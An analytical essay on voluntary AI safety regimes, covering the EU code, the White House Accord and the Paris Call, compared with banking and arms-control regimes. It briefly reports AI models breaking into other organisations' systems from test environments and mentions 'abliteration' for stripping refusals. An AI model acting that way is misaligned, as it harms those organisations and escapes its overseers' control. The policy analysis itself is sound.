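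Suppose that proving compliance costs a company €5 million by its own method and €2 million through the code. If the code's extra duties cost it €1 million, because it already does most of what they require, signing saves it €2 million. If they cost €6 million, because it would have to change how it collects data, signing loses it €3 million. Two companies could therefore make opposite choices without a thought for politics. (These figures are invented, and the real ones may well be small beside a contract with the Pentagon. Politics could then easily tip the decision.)

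### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was on the wrong path, that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some measures, which he did not name, went far beyond the AI Act.

The code's copyright chapter is a plausible reason for Meta's refusal. Authors were suing Meta in the United States for training its models on pirated books, so it might have hesitated to make new promises about piracy sites. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, shared some of Meta's worries. He warned that the code might depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets, but Google signed anyway. Meta's objections were therefore probably real, but they did not force it to refuse. Meta also did not object to safety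 frameworks as such, since it had published its own in February.

Meta had a political reason to refuse the code in addition to its legal objections. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had said in January 2025 that the company would work with Trump to resist foreign governments that went after American companies. That spring, the US mission to the EU urged the Commission to drop the code. Refusing to sign was an easy way for Meta to show that Zuckerberg had meant what he said.

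Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the code, which their own government had lobbied against. If loyalty to Washington had decided their choices, at least some of them would have refused. European companies were not united behind the code either. Kaplan cited an open letter in which more than 40 of them asked the EU to delay the Act. Mistral's chief executive had signed that letter, and Mistral signed the code a week later.

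Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The choice is hard to explain as an allegiance signal. Musk was publicly quarrelling with Trump that summer, and a company that wanted to defy Brussels would be unlikely to sign the most demanding chapter. Conviction is the more likely explanation, since Musk had also supported a California AI safety bill in 2024 that much of the industry opposed. Because companies could sign individual chapters, xAI could endorse the safety provisions without accepting the rest. Meta had the same option and didn't use it, which suggests that its objection went beyond copyright, or that it wanted the refusal to be noticed.

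### How the White House Accord came about

An American president sponsored the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, but a company wrote the first draft. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Administration officials helped to shape the text.

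Trump signed the accord along with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Meta's signature is hard to read as a concession to the White House, because Meta had drafted the text and would naturally have chosen obligations it could accept. The accord may also have been a way to forestall stricter rules. It says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but it creates no legal duties.

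The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control and audit. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
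2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already check their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and a board audit committee. But accountants work to detailed standards their clients don't write, and a public body inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The accord leaves its signatories to set the standards at regular meetings. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions one existing framework for auditing AI, which a startup released in 2025 with advice from several AI companies.

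The clause about hacking addressed known failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. A company with such a record has good reason to promise better controls, regardless of who is president.

The ceremony resembled a show of political allegiance. The accord's name uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him saying that "the biggest people in the world signed that". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership for the companies accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Basu calls a bogeyman to Trump's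 movement, called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used nearly the same words. A critic of the industry and a friend of the White House could both sign because the text did not require them to agree on what should come next.

### The deadlines of December and January

The accord originally had no timetable. The administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed dates, which the White House published on 3 December 2026. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

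| Deadline | Commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
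| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by a committee of independent directors | Barely, since the promise is only to aim |

These dates add technical content to a text that had little, the opposite of what happened to the shipping framework. They remain voluntary, and none applies to the auditors' work, so a company could hire a firm on 31 December and receive its first report years later.

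The task force's leaders give the companies a further reason to comply. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Two of the vice-chairs at the meeting were Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research, and Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission. Trump appointed both to those jobs in 2025. The companies were agreeing to deadlines with officials whose agencies could buy from them or sue them, which may make their promises more reliable for as long as the administration cares about them.

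### Two texts in six weeks

Six weeks after the accord, companies could sign another safety text, Macron's Paris Call. The two overlap and differ most on the role of governments.

| Subject | White House Accord | Company part of the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | An external auditor assesses each company's controls | Companies support independent evaluation of models "where appropriate" |
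| Role of governments | Possible laws later | National authorities set or recognise safety standards and oversee compliance |
| Public information | No commitment | Companies disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Shutting models down | No commitment | Companies build ways to do it, including during training |
| Board of directors | An independent committee | "Independent oversight", in no particular form |
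| Liability for large-scale damage | No commitment | Governments recognise that the law should make responsibility clear |
| Open-weight models | No commitment | Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards |
| Deadlines | Five, added in December | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord. Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed only the Paris Call, along with several smaller companies. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine companies that signed the Paris Call, while Stanciuc counts ten, including the Japanese company Sakana AI. Sorting the companies into an American camp and a European one, with Anthropic and OpenAI between them, may be too simple.

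Invitations partly explain which companies signed. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian, so their absence from a White House ceremony is unsurprising. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder to explain, because Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were both at the lunch. The two companies may have declined to sign, or the organisers may have wanted only certain companies. For Paris, Macron said he had gathered the leaders of the largest AI laboratories, but it is unclear whether he asked Google and Meta to sign.

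The liability clause is a weak explanation for why Google did not sign. It is addressed to policymakers and presents clearer law partly as a way to give companies legal certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, though they had as much to fear as Google did from lawsuits over damage caused by frontier models.

The Call's language on open weights doesn't do much to explain who signed either. It mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, which is possible when anyone can download the model. Meta built its reputation in AI on downloadable models and might dislike the clause. But Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts such models, depend on them at least as much, and both signed. The clause also asks developers to preserve the benefits of openness.

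A company that had signed the EU code had already agreed to evaluations, outside testing and incident reports, so the Paris Call added little. Of the seven companies in the earlier table that signed the whole code, five signed the Paris Call, and none of the other three did. The rule that a company signs the Paris Call if it signed the whole code therefore fits eight of the ten companies, while the rule that a company signs either the American text or the French one fits seven. Without Mistral and Cohere, the rules fit six and five of the remaining eight. With so few companies, a difference of one is no reason to prefer either rule.

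Existing duties don't easily explain Google's absence in 2026. It had accepted European oversight in 2025 by joining the EU code, which was more demanding than the Paris Call. Google and Facebook (now Meta) had also signed Macron's 2018 text on cybersecurity and the Christchurch Call, both of which Trump's first administration refused to join. The two companies' absence in 2026 might mean that American companies have become more careful about appearing beside Macron. It might equally mean that Google saw no point in repeating promises it had made elsewhere. Because Google joined the EU code, loyalty to Washington seems unlikely to be the full explanation, but an outsider can't say much more without knowing whether Google was invited.

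Meta's record is more consistent. It refused the EU code, drafted the American alternative and is absent from the Paris Call. The accord and the code both provide for outside scrutiny, so Meta accepted scrutiny from one sponsor and declined it from another. This is only weak evidence of political allegiance, because the code, unlike the accord, comes with a regulator and a copyright chapter. Meta's choices fit a sincere preference for self-regulation at least as well as they fit allegiance to Trump, though Meta would have good reason to welcome the overlap between the two.

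OpenAI's two signatures are better evidence against the idea of two camps than Anthropic's. Anthropic was already out of favour with Trump's supporters, so it had less goodwill to lose by going to Paris. OpenAI had more to lose, yet it signed a French text that its own government had declined to sign. Either it expected no punishment, or it thought the content or the European market was worth the risk.

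### What would show that the accord changed conduct

The companies that signed the accord already followed several of its practices, as Deutscher reported and Rugaber and colleagues also found. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and since June 2026 a presidential order had offered a voluntary government review of models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A company's announcement that it has a safety team would therefore be little evidence that the accord had changed its practices. Even a delayed release would not necessarily be a result of the accord, since OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

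Changes in practice are most worth watching at the companies with the furthest to go. If Nvidia or xAI hired an outside auditor for the first time, gave it access to unreleased models and let it publish criticism, that would be a change. A company that already used outside evaluators might just be renaming an existing arrangement if it made the same announcement.

Companies that did not sign provide a rough comparison. For example, if three of the six signatories had an outside auditor before the accord and all six had one a year later, their share would have risen by 50 percentage points. If the number with an auditor among the four other companies in the table rose from one to two over the same year, their share would have risen by 25 points without the accord. The accord could then account for at most the remaining 25 points of the signatories' increase, or one and a half companies. Even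 that estimate would be generous, because the hacking incidents and the EU's power to levy fines, which the AI Act set to begin in August 2026, put more pressure on some companies than on others.

The best evidence would come from a disagreement inside a company. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The accord's second and fourth layers are meant to address that situation by requiring an internal team to see that faults are fixed and a board committee to hear about them. If a team at one of the six companies found a serious fault and the board delayed a profitable model until it was fixed, the accord might deserve some of the credit. But the accord does not require anyone to publish such cases, so outsiders would learn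 of one only if the company, its auditor or a whistleblower told them.

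## How does political signalling weaken a regime's technical content?

The damage to the shipping framework and the climate convention had several causes, so those cases don't show how much of it came from signalling. A simple model shows how signalling could weaken a regime and what to look for in real ones.

### Five states and one text

Suppose five states, A to E, are deciding whether to sign a text on testing AI models. Each would gain something from taking part, such as safer models and access to the others' test results. Call that benefit v. Carrying out the text costs every state the same amount, s, which measures how strict the text is. Each state also gets a political payoff, p, from being seen to sign. The payoff is positive if the state's friends approve and negative if they object. A state signs if

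v + p ≥ s

Let s be 5. If nobody cares who signs, p is zero for everyone, and only A and B sign. Now suppose the text gains a sponsor. Signing then adds 3 points for each of the sponsor's friends, B, D and E, and subtracts 3 points for each of its rivals, A and C.

| State | Benefit (v) | Signs without politics? | Political payoff (p) | v + p | Signs with politics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Yes | −3 | 3 | No |
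| B | 5 | Yes | +3 | 8 | Yes |
| C | 4 | No | −3 | 1 | No |
| D | 3 | No | +3 | 6 | Yes |
| E | 2 | No | +3 | 5 | Yes |

The regime now has three members instead of two, so the sponsor can announce that it is growing. But A, which valued the regime most, has stayed out, and D and E have joined although the text's burdens outweigh its benefits for them.

D and E also have little reason to carry out the text. Suppose their friends reward the signature without checking whether they follow through, and a signatory that does nothing gets no benefit from the regime, perhaps because the others stop sharing results with it. D then gets 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 by carrying out the text and 3 by ignoring it. E gets 0 by carrying it out and 3 by ignoring it. B gets 3 either way, so assume that it carries out the text.

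To win A back, the drafters would have to cut s to 3. D would then carry out the text too, because its benefit would cover the cost. Multiplying the strictness of the text by the number of states that carry it out gives a rough measure of what the regime achieves.

| Situation | Strictness | Signatories | States that do the work | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No politics | 5 | A, B | A, B | 10 |
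| Politics | 5 | B, D, E | B | 5 |
| Politics, softer text | 3 | A, B, D, E | A, B, D | 9 |
| Politics, but friends reward only the work | 5 | B, D, E | B, D, E | 15 |

Dilution, the weakening of technical content through softer wording or laxer practice, is therefore sensible here because it raises the total from 5 to 9. The regime still achieves slightly less than it did without politics, despite having twice as many signatories. The last row is more encouraging because D and E have to earn their political payoffs, which are the same size.

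Signatures also become misleading. Without politics, signatories value the regime at 5.5 on average and other states value it at 3. With politics, the averages are 3.3 for signatories and 5 for other states. Under pooling, onlookers can infer nothing about commitment from a signature, but here they would be wrong to take it as a sign of greater commitment.

States that care about the subject but can't join may start a rival forum. If friends of A and C offered them a text with a strictness of 4 and the usual 3 points for signing, both would sign it and do the work. The two forums together would achieve 13, so a rival forum isn't always a loss. But if each tests models in its own way, nobody can compare the results, and a company that sells to both groups has to pass both sets of tests.

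The payoffs can also reverse, for instance when the sponsor loses an election. If A and C now gain 3 points by signing and B, D and E lose 3, all three members leave and A and C join, although nobody has changed the text. B withdraws its engineers and probably stops sending its test data.

The model treats v as fixed, which makes the regime look more effective than it would be. B would probably value the regime less without A's test results. If B's benefit fell from 5 to 4, B would still sign but would no longer do the work the commitment requires, and every signatory would then be ignoring the text.

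### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a useful test because its members changed the rules twice and the dates are public. Banks launched it in 2021, under the United Nations Environment Programme, to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Its big American members left around the time Trump returned to office.

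The alliance's technical content was growing before the exits. UNEP FI (2024), the United Nations finance initiative that convened the alliance, announced in March 2024 that members had voted to extend their targets to their capital-markets business, which involves helping clients issue shares and bonds. For some banks, this business is the largest source of the emissions attributed to them.

Trump won the presidential election that November. Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December. Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon followed, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. JPMorgan was the last of the six biggest American banks to leave, on 7 January 2025, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025).

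In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. ABN AMRO's *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*, a note from a Dutch bank, describes what changed:

| Subject | Old rule | Rule from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, "striving for" 1.5°C |
| Setting targets | Required within 18 months of joining | Encouraged |
| Departing from the guidelines | The bank must explain why | No explanation needed |
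| Coal | The bank must state a target year for phasing it out | More relaxed |

Nearly everything that an outsider could have checked became weaker. The alliance said that members had acted "in response to changing external circumstances and member needs", according to Argus Media's *Net zero banking body ups flexibility for climate goals* (2025). Its chair gave a more technical reason, telling Furness (2025) in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* that the rules should reflect the slow pace of change in the real economy. Both reasons may be sincere. But the American banks had already left, so the softer text cannot have caused their exits. The vote looks like an attempt to keep the remaining members, much like cutting s in the model.

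The attempt failed. The exits had spread from the United States to Canada, according to ESG Dive (2025), and by late August HSBC and Barclays had left too. Triodos, a small Dutch bank, left in April for the opposite reason. Its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), wrote in *Triodos Chief Economist calls for robust regulation beyond voluntary standards* that the bank was responding directly to the vote that lowered the alliance's ambition. Nobody in the five-state model leaves because a text has become too soft, but Triodos's exit makes sense, because a bank that joined to show its customers that it met a demanding standard gets much less from one that most banks could meet.

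In August the alliance paused its work and asked members whether to replace membership with published guidance, UNEP FI announced. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reported that the technical guidance would stay public, so banks can still use it to set targets, though none has promised the others to follow it.

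### Were the banks afraid of antitrust law?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a group of competing banks that set joint rules about lending, and some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke the law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It’s Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024) also mentions investigations and lawsuits by Republican lawmakers over the financial industry's climate efforts.

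This explanation fits the way the alliance ended. The legal risk came from belonging to a group of competitors, so a lower target would not have removed it. HSBC and Barclays, which do business in America, left after the targets fell. Published guidance with no members is much harder to describe as a conspiracy. The banks' silence fits too. Neither Wells Fargo nor JPMorgan gave a reason for leaving, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). A bank that wanted credit from the new administration would probably have publicised its exit more, although a quiet exit may also please Washington without annoying customers elsewhere.

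The timing suggests that the law alone was not the reason. All six American exits came after the election. In December 2024 the antitrust statutes were the same as when the banks joined, but different people would soon be enforcing them. Mortgage Professional America's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance* reports that Sarah Kemmitt, the head of the alliance's secretariat, wrote to members on 31 December about the difficult political environment and expected more American departures. The six exits are also not independent evidence, because each bank could see the others leaving and the last to leave would have attracted all the attention.

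Stegeman offers a less flattering explanation, that banks retreat when climate promises could cost them money. This is plausible, because the stricter rules approved in March 2024 would have affected Wall Street's big share and bond businesses. But none of the six banks left in the eight months between that vote and the election.

The banks were most likely avoiding a threat, as some governments probably were in the shipping vote, so their exits are poor evidence of loyalty to Trump. This matters little for the model, because p can represent a legal threat as well as a friend's approval. In either case the disadvantage came from being listed as a member, and softer targets did not change that.

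The equivalent alliance for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. It resumed in October but no longer asked members to commit to net-zero portfolios by 2050. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) quotes the alliance's explanation, which mentions "jurisdictional realities" and signatories from a wider range of markets.

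### Does a wider membership need a weaker text?

Many scholars have assumed that an agreement can be broad or deep but not both. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defined depth as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper replied to researchers who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues argued that states mostly choose treaties they will find easy to keep. They compared the researchers' reasoning to counting the wrong notes at school concerts and deciding that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras that rehearse less have chosen easier pieces.

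They illustrated the point with two countries that each have a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. If each threatens to raise its tariff again for two periods, that is enough to stop the other from cheating on a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment could sustain a cut of only about 37%. Members of a voluntary regime usually have no such threat, so on this argument they will keep only shallow promises. Perfect compliance with a declaration may just mean that it required nothing new.

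Even without politics, the five-state model has a trade-off between strictness and participation. A strictness of 5 attracts two states and achieves 10, a strictness of 4 attracts three and achieves 12, and a strictness of 3 attracts four and also achieves 12. Softening the text helps up to a point, but no single level achieves more than 12.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off depends on making every member accept the same level. If each of the five states accepted a strictness equal to its own benefit, all of them would sign and the total would be 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20. In Gilligan's own, more elaborate model, one state proposes a pollution limit for each of the others, and members punish a cheater by polluting freely for a while. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty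 and a dirtier one would emit 2, for 6 in total. A treaty among the four cleaner states cuts the total to about 3.5. Including the dirtier state cuts it to about 2.2, partly because three of the cleaner states accept lower limits when they get something in return.

The Montreal Protocol, which set different limits on ozone-depleting chemicals for different countries, covered 82% of world consumption of the main ones when it took effect in 1989. But Gilligan's result relies on conditions that voluntary regimes rarely meet. It assumes that members can punish cheats and that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses, so nobody can stay out and enjoy the others' cuts. The earlier political payoffs would also lower the total from 20 to 14, because A would accept a strictness of no more than 3 and C no more than 1. That is still much better than the 9 that the softer common text achieved.

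Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, add that the supposed dilemma is too simple because depth has several dimensions. The Paris Agreement, for example, is strict about reporting but lenient about targets. Drafters who want more signatories therefore don't have to weaken every part of a regime, as the banks nearly did.

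### What exits do to trust

A member that leaves to make a political point may lose more than it expects. *Damaged Relations*, a working paper by Schmidt (2023), compares how often other states ratified treaties with a country before and after it left one. It covers 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and concentrates on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, since later leavers may only be following.

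In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state, compared with states outside the treaty. Companies outside the White House Accord could serve as a similar comparison group for its signatories.

Schmidt argues that members react to an exit because they were the ones let down and had to defend the treaty in public. If leaving simply gave a country a reputation for unreliability, states outside the treaty should also have become more cautious, since exits are public, but they did not react. The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention, and a government that leaves as a signal wants attention. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, and an agreement on frontier AI could easily involve both security and trade.

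A fall of 7.9% is modest, and the effect is probably smaller for a voluntary regime, because leaving one breaks no legal obligation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) that countries that leave international organisations look riskier to investors but on average suffer little material harm. A government that thinks an exit will be popular at home may well accept those consequences.

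### What exits do to the regime

A member's exit rarely destroys an international organisation. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. The departure of an ordinary member did not raise the risk of death, and neither did several departures in the same year. An organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founding member left, but the estimated risk fell almost to zero when an economically powerful member left.

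Both results are weaker than they look because only about 0.7% of the organisations died in an average year. The data include 100 exits by powerful states, so even if those exits made no difference, fewer than one death would be expected in the year after them. There were 74 exits by founders, and a fivefold risk would mean only two or three deaths. The study is therefore better evidence that organisations can survive losing a powerful member than that the loss helps them.

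The banking alliance closed nine months after JPMorgan left, so it was much more fragile than most of these organisations. It had no treaty, its members were companies that one government could threaten, and it was four years old. Earlier research that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite found that young organisations are more likely to shut down, and those with large secretariats are less likely to. A new regime on frontier AI would be young and would probably have a small secretariat.

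Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and found that about half of the countries that left later returned. But absences can be long. The United States left UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, in 1983, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. It has been outside for about 25 of the past 43 years. Officials can't plan a long research programme around a member that keeps leaving, and a country's return doesn't recover data that nobody collected while it was away.

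When a powerful member leaves an organization, other countries sometimes follow. After Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that governments may leave together because they share a complaint rather than because they are imitating each other, and that most exits do not lead to others.

An exit can also make work easier for those who stay. Members of the World Health Organization agreed a pandemic treaty after the United States had decided to leave, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that a treaty of that scope would have been possible with the Americans taking part. They also expect the loss of American contributions to reduce the organisation's knowledge and programmes. The banks' alliance lost members without gaining this benefit, because those who stayed used their new freedom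 to weaken the rules.

### Letting rivals in or keeping them out

In the five-state model, the sponsor's rivals stay out because joining would hurt them politically. Sponsors may also prefer to keep rivals out, since Davis and Pratt found that states tend to join organisations alongside their allies. In *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, a review of Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs*, Carnegie (2024) asks when excluding rivals is wise.

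Letting a rival in allows members to talk to it during a crisis and clear up misunderstandings. Its officials may come to share some of the other members' views, and it may come to depend on ties it would be sorry to lose. Rivals also gain the most economically from common membership, because they find it hardest to cooperate elsewhere. If every sponsor keeps its rivals out, the world may end up with competing sets of institutions.

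The case for keeping rivals out is that membership could make them stronger, and that they might cheat or obstruct. Russia, for example, has used its veto to block updates to Wassenaar's control lists. A rival can also pass on what it learns. Members of the US Congress have proposed bills against sharing information with the United Nations because of its reputation for leaks. Leaks are a serious worry for frontier AI, since a report on how to make a model help with a cyberattack is useful to attackers.

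Admitting only friends also has a drawback. Davis found that organisations often accept states for geopolitical reasons before their economies are ready for the demands of membership. Carnegie points out that this can make agreement harder and lower compliance, so an organisation can perform badly partly because of how it chose its members. In the model, states like D and E cause the same problem.

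Carnegie suggests several options between admitting rivals and excluding them. An organisation can give rivals a seat but protect sensitive information, or put technical experts in charge instead of politicians. Its friendlier members can form a smaller group for some tasks, as about 50 members of the World Trade Organization did in 2020 after its appeals body stopped working. States can also keep two similar organisations, one that includes rivals and one that doesn't, and move work between them when relations change. But the two organisations may duplicate work, and governments may choose whichever imposes fewer conditions. Carnegie offers these ideas mainly as questions for research, and no study in the review shows that they protect technical work.

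### When politics strengthens a regime

An agreement with many members and weak requirements can become stricter later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members and soon included India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world. Its rules became more explicit and stricter as membership grew, and the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The banks' alliance had also tightened its rules by 2024, when it had far more members than at its launch. Critics who dismiss a declaration because its first version is vague may therefore be judging it too early.

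Trade agreements had an advantage over most voluntary regimes because a country can raise tariffs on a member that cheats and keep them low for everyone else, whereas it can't make its AI models less safe for one country only. Making commitments stricter also takes time, and the banks' alliance had only eight months between its stricter rules and the American election.

Political conflict sometimes brings members and money back. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2023 partly to stop China from gaining influence over global standards while the United States was absent. By one count, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, and some of the threats bring reform. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, found that when exits and threats of exit led to change, they often strengthened the institution.

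In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, and other members sped up their plans to spend 2% of national income on defence. They had already promised this in 2014, so another declaration of loyalty would not have answered his complaint. As in the last row of the table, the political reward depended on keeping the promise.

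## Which regimes kept their technical work going through political conflict?

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not survive its members' exits, but some older regimes have continued through wars, failed ratifications and changes of president. One possible reason is insulation, meaning design features that let technical work go on when political relations change. Another is that powerful governments wanted the work done and would have kept it going under any design.

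Most of the regimes with good records are binding agreements, so their members have legal duties that members of a voluntary regime don't. The closest to a voluntary regime is a network for monitoring compliance with a treaty that has never taken effect.

### A network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. The Geneva conference that negotiated it needed consensus to adopt it and failed to reach one, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

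The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. A factsheet from the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty to take effect, lists nine that are still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States, and it remained a signatory.

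In November 1996 the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a commission to have the monitoring network ready by the time the treaty took effect. This required building and running stations, so the network has produced data for decades even though the treaty is not in force. Lassina Zerbo, then the commission's head, told EARTH Magazine in *Beyond the bomb* that "we're basically operating the network … as if we were into force". A data centre in Vienna processes the readings and shares them with every signatory, including those that have not ratified the treaty.

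| Stations | What they detect | Certified by end of 2025 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |
| Total | | 293 | 321 |

These figures come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certification doesn't guarantee that a station is working. The network first reached full hydroacoustic coverage in 2026, when engineers repaired a damaged station (CTBTO, *HA08 North repaired*, 2026).

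The nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association reports that the network was only about 60% complete at the time of the first test, in October 2006, when 22 seismic stations picked up the explosion and a station in Yellowknife, Canada, detected radioactive traces. It located later tests more accurately, partly because it had more stations and partly because the explosions were larger.

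Technical work has also continued in countries that have not ratified the treaty. In 2025 the organisation certified an infrasound station in China, sent technicians to two Chinese radionuclide stations and recertified an American one after changes to it.

A dispute in February 2026 showed the limits of the CTBTO's monitoring network. American officials accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and one official put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart at that time. But it can identify a likely nuclear explosion only if the yield is at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. CTBTO (2026) said these events were far smaller. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the CTBTO's findings as a rebuttal,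 although those findings cannot rule out a very small test.

An on-site inspection might have settled the question, but states can request one only once the treaty is in force. The network also depends on the countries that host it. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, published by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, notes that a 2020 US government report described China blocking access to its seismic sensors.

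### Navies that kept meeting

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years in which their ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The rules included steps to avoid collisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Delegations from the two navies would meet every year, alternating between the two countries, to review the past year's incidents. Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to its management by naval officers, some of whom had to apply the rules at sea, rather than by career diplomats.

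The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan tested this arrangement. In April 1980 the Americans complained of eight incidents involving a US Navy ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser at the Pentagon argued that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went but declined the usual trips outside Moscow, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

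In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the United States protested through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped. Soviet officers were conciliatory at the next review. An American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

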